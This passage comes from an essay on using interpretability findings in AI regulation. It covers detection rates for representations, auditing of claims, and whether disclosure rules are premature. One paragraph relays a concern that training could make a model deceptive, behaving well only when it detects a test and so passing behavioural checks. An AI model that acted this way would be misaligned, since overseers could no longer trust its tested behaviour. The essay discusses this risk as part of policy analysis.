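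A network can also carry a unit's information without containing that unit. In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a small network, with a quarter as many neurons, to imitate one layer of Gemma. About 9% of the original neurons had a close counterpart in the small network. Another 7% had no close counterpart, but the small network's output still carried most of their signal.

How far a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the model has the representation, and let *s* be the chance that the search finds it if it is there. If the search never gives a false alarm, the probability that the model has the representation after an unsuccessful search is

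$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{not found})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

If *p* is 20% and *s* is 93%, the probability falls to 1.7%. If *s* is 25.6%, it falls only to 15.7%. Those values of *s* come from searches for neurons and are stand-ins, since nobody knows the rate for a concept such as nerve agent synthesis. The developer would have to measure it. A rule could say:

> A developer that reports finding no representation of a capability must state where and how it searched, and how often the same search found capabilities known to be present.

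For interpretability methods in general, Lan and colleagues recommend showing that a method recovers a known mechanism before applying it to a model nobody understands. They point to InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits. A developer could run a more realistic test by fine-tuning a copy of its own model to have the dangerous ability and checking whether the search detects the difference. An ability planted this way may be easier to find than one learned in ordinary training, so the measured detection rate would probably be too high.

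A second method also helps, as Anthropic's verbalizer did when the company's researchers found no latent for awareness of a grader.

### Auditing the claims

The draft rules all depend on somebody competent checking the reports. Lan and colleagues propose a three-part system for this. The first part is a public platform for replications, criticisms, negative results and unfinished experiments, which are now scattered over forums, chat servers and private messages. The second is the living guidelines. The third is a tool that links each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it.

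The third part is the most interesting for a disclosure. For example, a claim that a certain latent makes a model refuse dangerous requests depends on the latent's name, the dictionary and a steering experiment. If another laboratory showed that steering with random directions worked equally well, the tool would mark the claim as doubtful and alert everyone following it. Lan and colleagues suggest that language models could trace long chains of these dependencies and that software could estimate how certain each claim is, with people checking the results.

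They also describe an imagined audit of a model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The original researchers cite activation patching as evidence that certain parts of the model do the reasoning. The auditors fix the versions, check the prompts and repeat the main results with new seeds, and find no discrepancies. Then they notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the answer "urgent". When they compare the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the supposedly important parts have little effect or the opposite effect.

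An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each answer's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the answers' logits.

| Answer | Logit before patch | Probability before | Logit after patch | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | 21% | 1 | 42% |
| Not urgent | 1 | 21% | 1 | 42% |
| Anything else | 2 | 58% | 0 | 16% |

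The patch doubles the probability of "urgent" only by making irrelevant answers less likely. It doesn't help the model choose between "urgent" and "not urgent". In the imagined audit, the study had a complete record and reproducible results, but its conclusion was wrong. It would still have met a rule that required only provenance.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their platform does not yet have active users. They leave open who would govern the guidelines, how a regulator would enforce them and how anyone could afford exhaustive tests on frontier models. A public platform also can't solve the problem of closed weights. Outside researchers could criticise the reasoning in a developer's report, but only auditors with access could repeat the experiments.

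### Too early, or late already

The case for waiting is that behavioural tests measure what regulators care about, such as how often a model misuses credentials, and need no dictionary. Internal methods often do not beat simpler ones even at their own tasks. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. If the law required internal reports now, developers might assign their interpretability staff to report on units that the field will have dropped in two years.

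Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a general version of this argument in June 2026. He recalled that legislation written too early had risked creating "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, their tests and any serious incidents, hoping the evidence would later allow more precise rules.

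Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives the main reason not to rely on behaviour alone. He thinks training could give a model a tendency to deceive, and that solid real-world evidence of this is lacking partly because researchers cannot catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would pass every behavioural test it detected. Amodei also argues that nobody can stop the progress of AI but that people can still influence the order in which things are built. He calls for light-touch rules on transparency about safety practices, which fall short of a duty to report features.

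According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he has since come to favor stricter regulation in general, considering transparency laws insufficient and wanting "more serious and binding regulation". This change in his view does not make the science of features any more settled, so it is weak support for a detailed duty to report them.

Lan and colleagues answer the objection that standards are premature by arguing that early attempts expose disagreements, and that the research will become harder to organise the longer people wait. A more practical reason not to delay disclosure requirements is that developers already publish internal findings and cite them in arguments that a model is safe to release. If they delete the checkpoint or the dictionary, no later law can recover the evidence. Keeping those files costs little compared with training the model.

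These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different duties. It would be premature to require developers to search every model for a fixed list of features. But a rule could require developers to keep records and test the claim whenever they rely on an internal finding, without anyone having to decide what a feature is. Behavioural tests could proceed at the same time.

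Under the narrower duty, a developer that never looks inside its models has nothing to report, which could discourage developers from looking. A regulator could reduce this incentive by requiring every developer to state whether it examined the model's internals before release and, if it did not, why.
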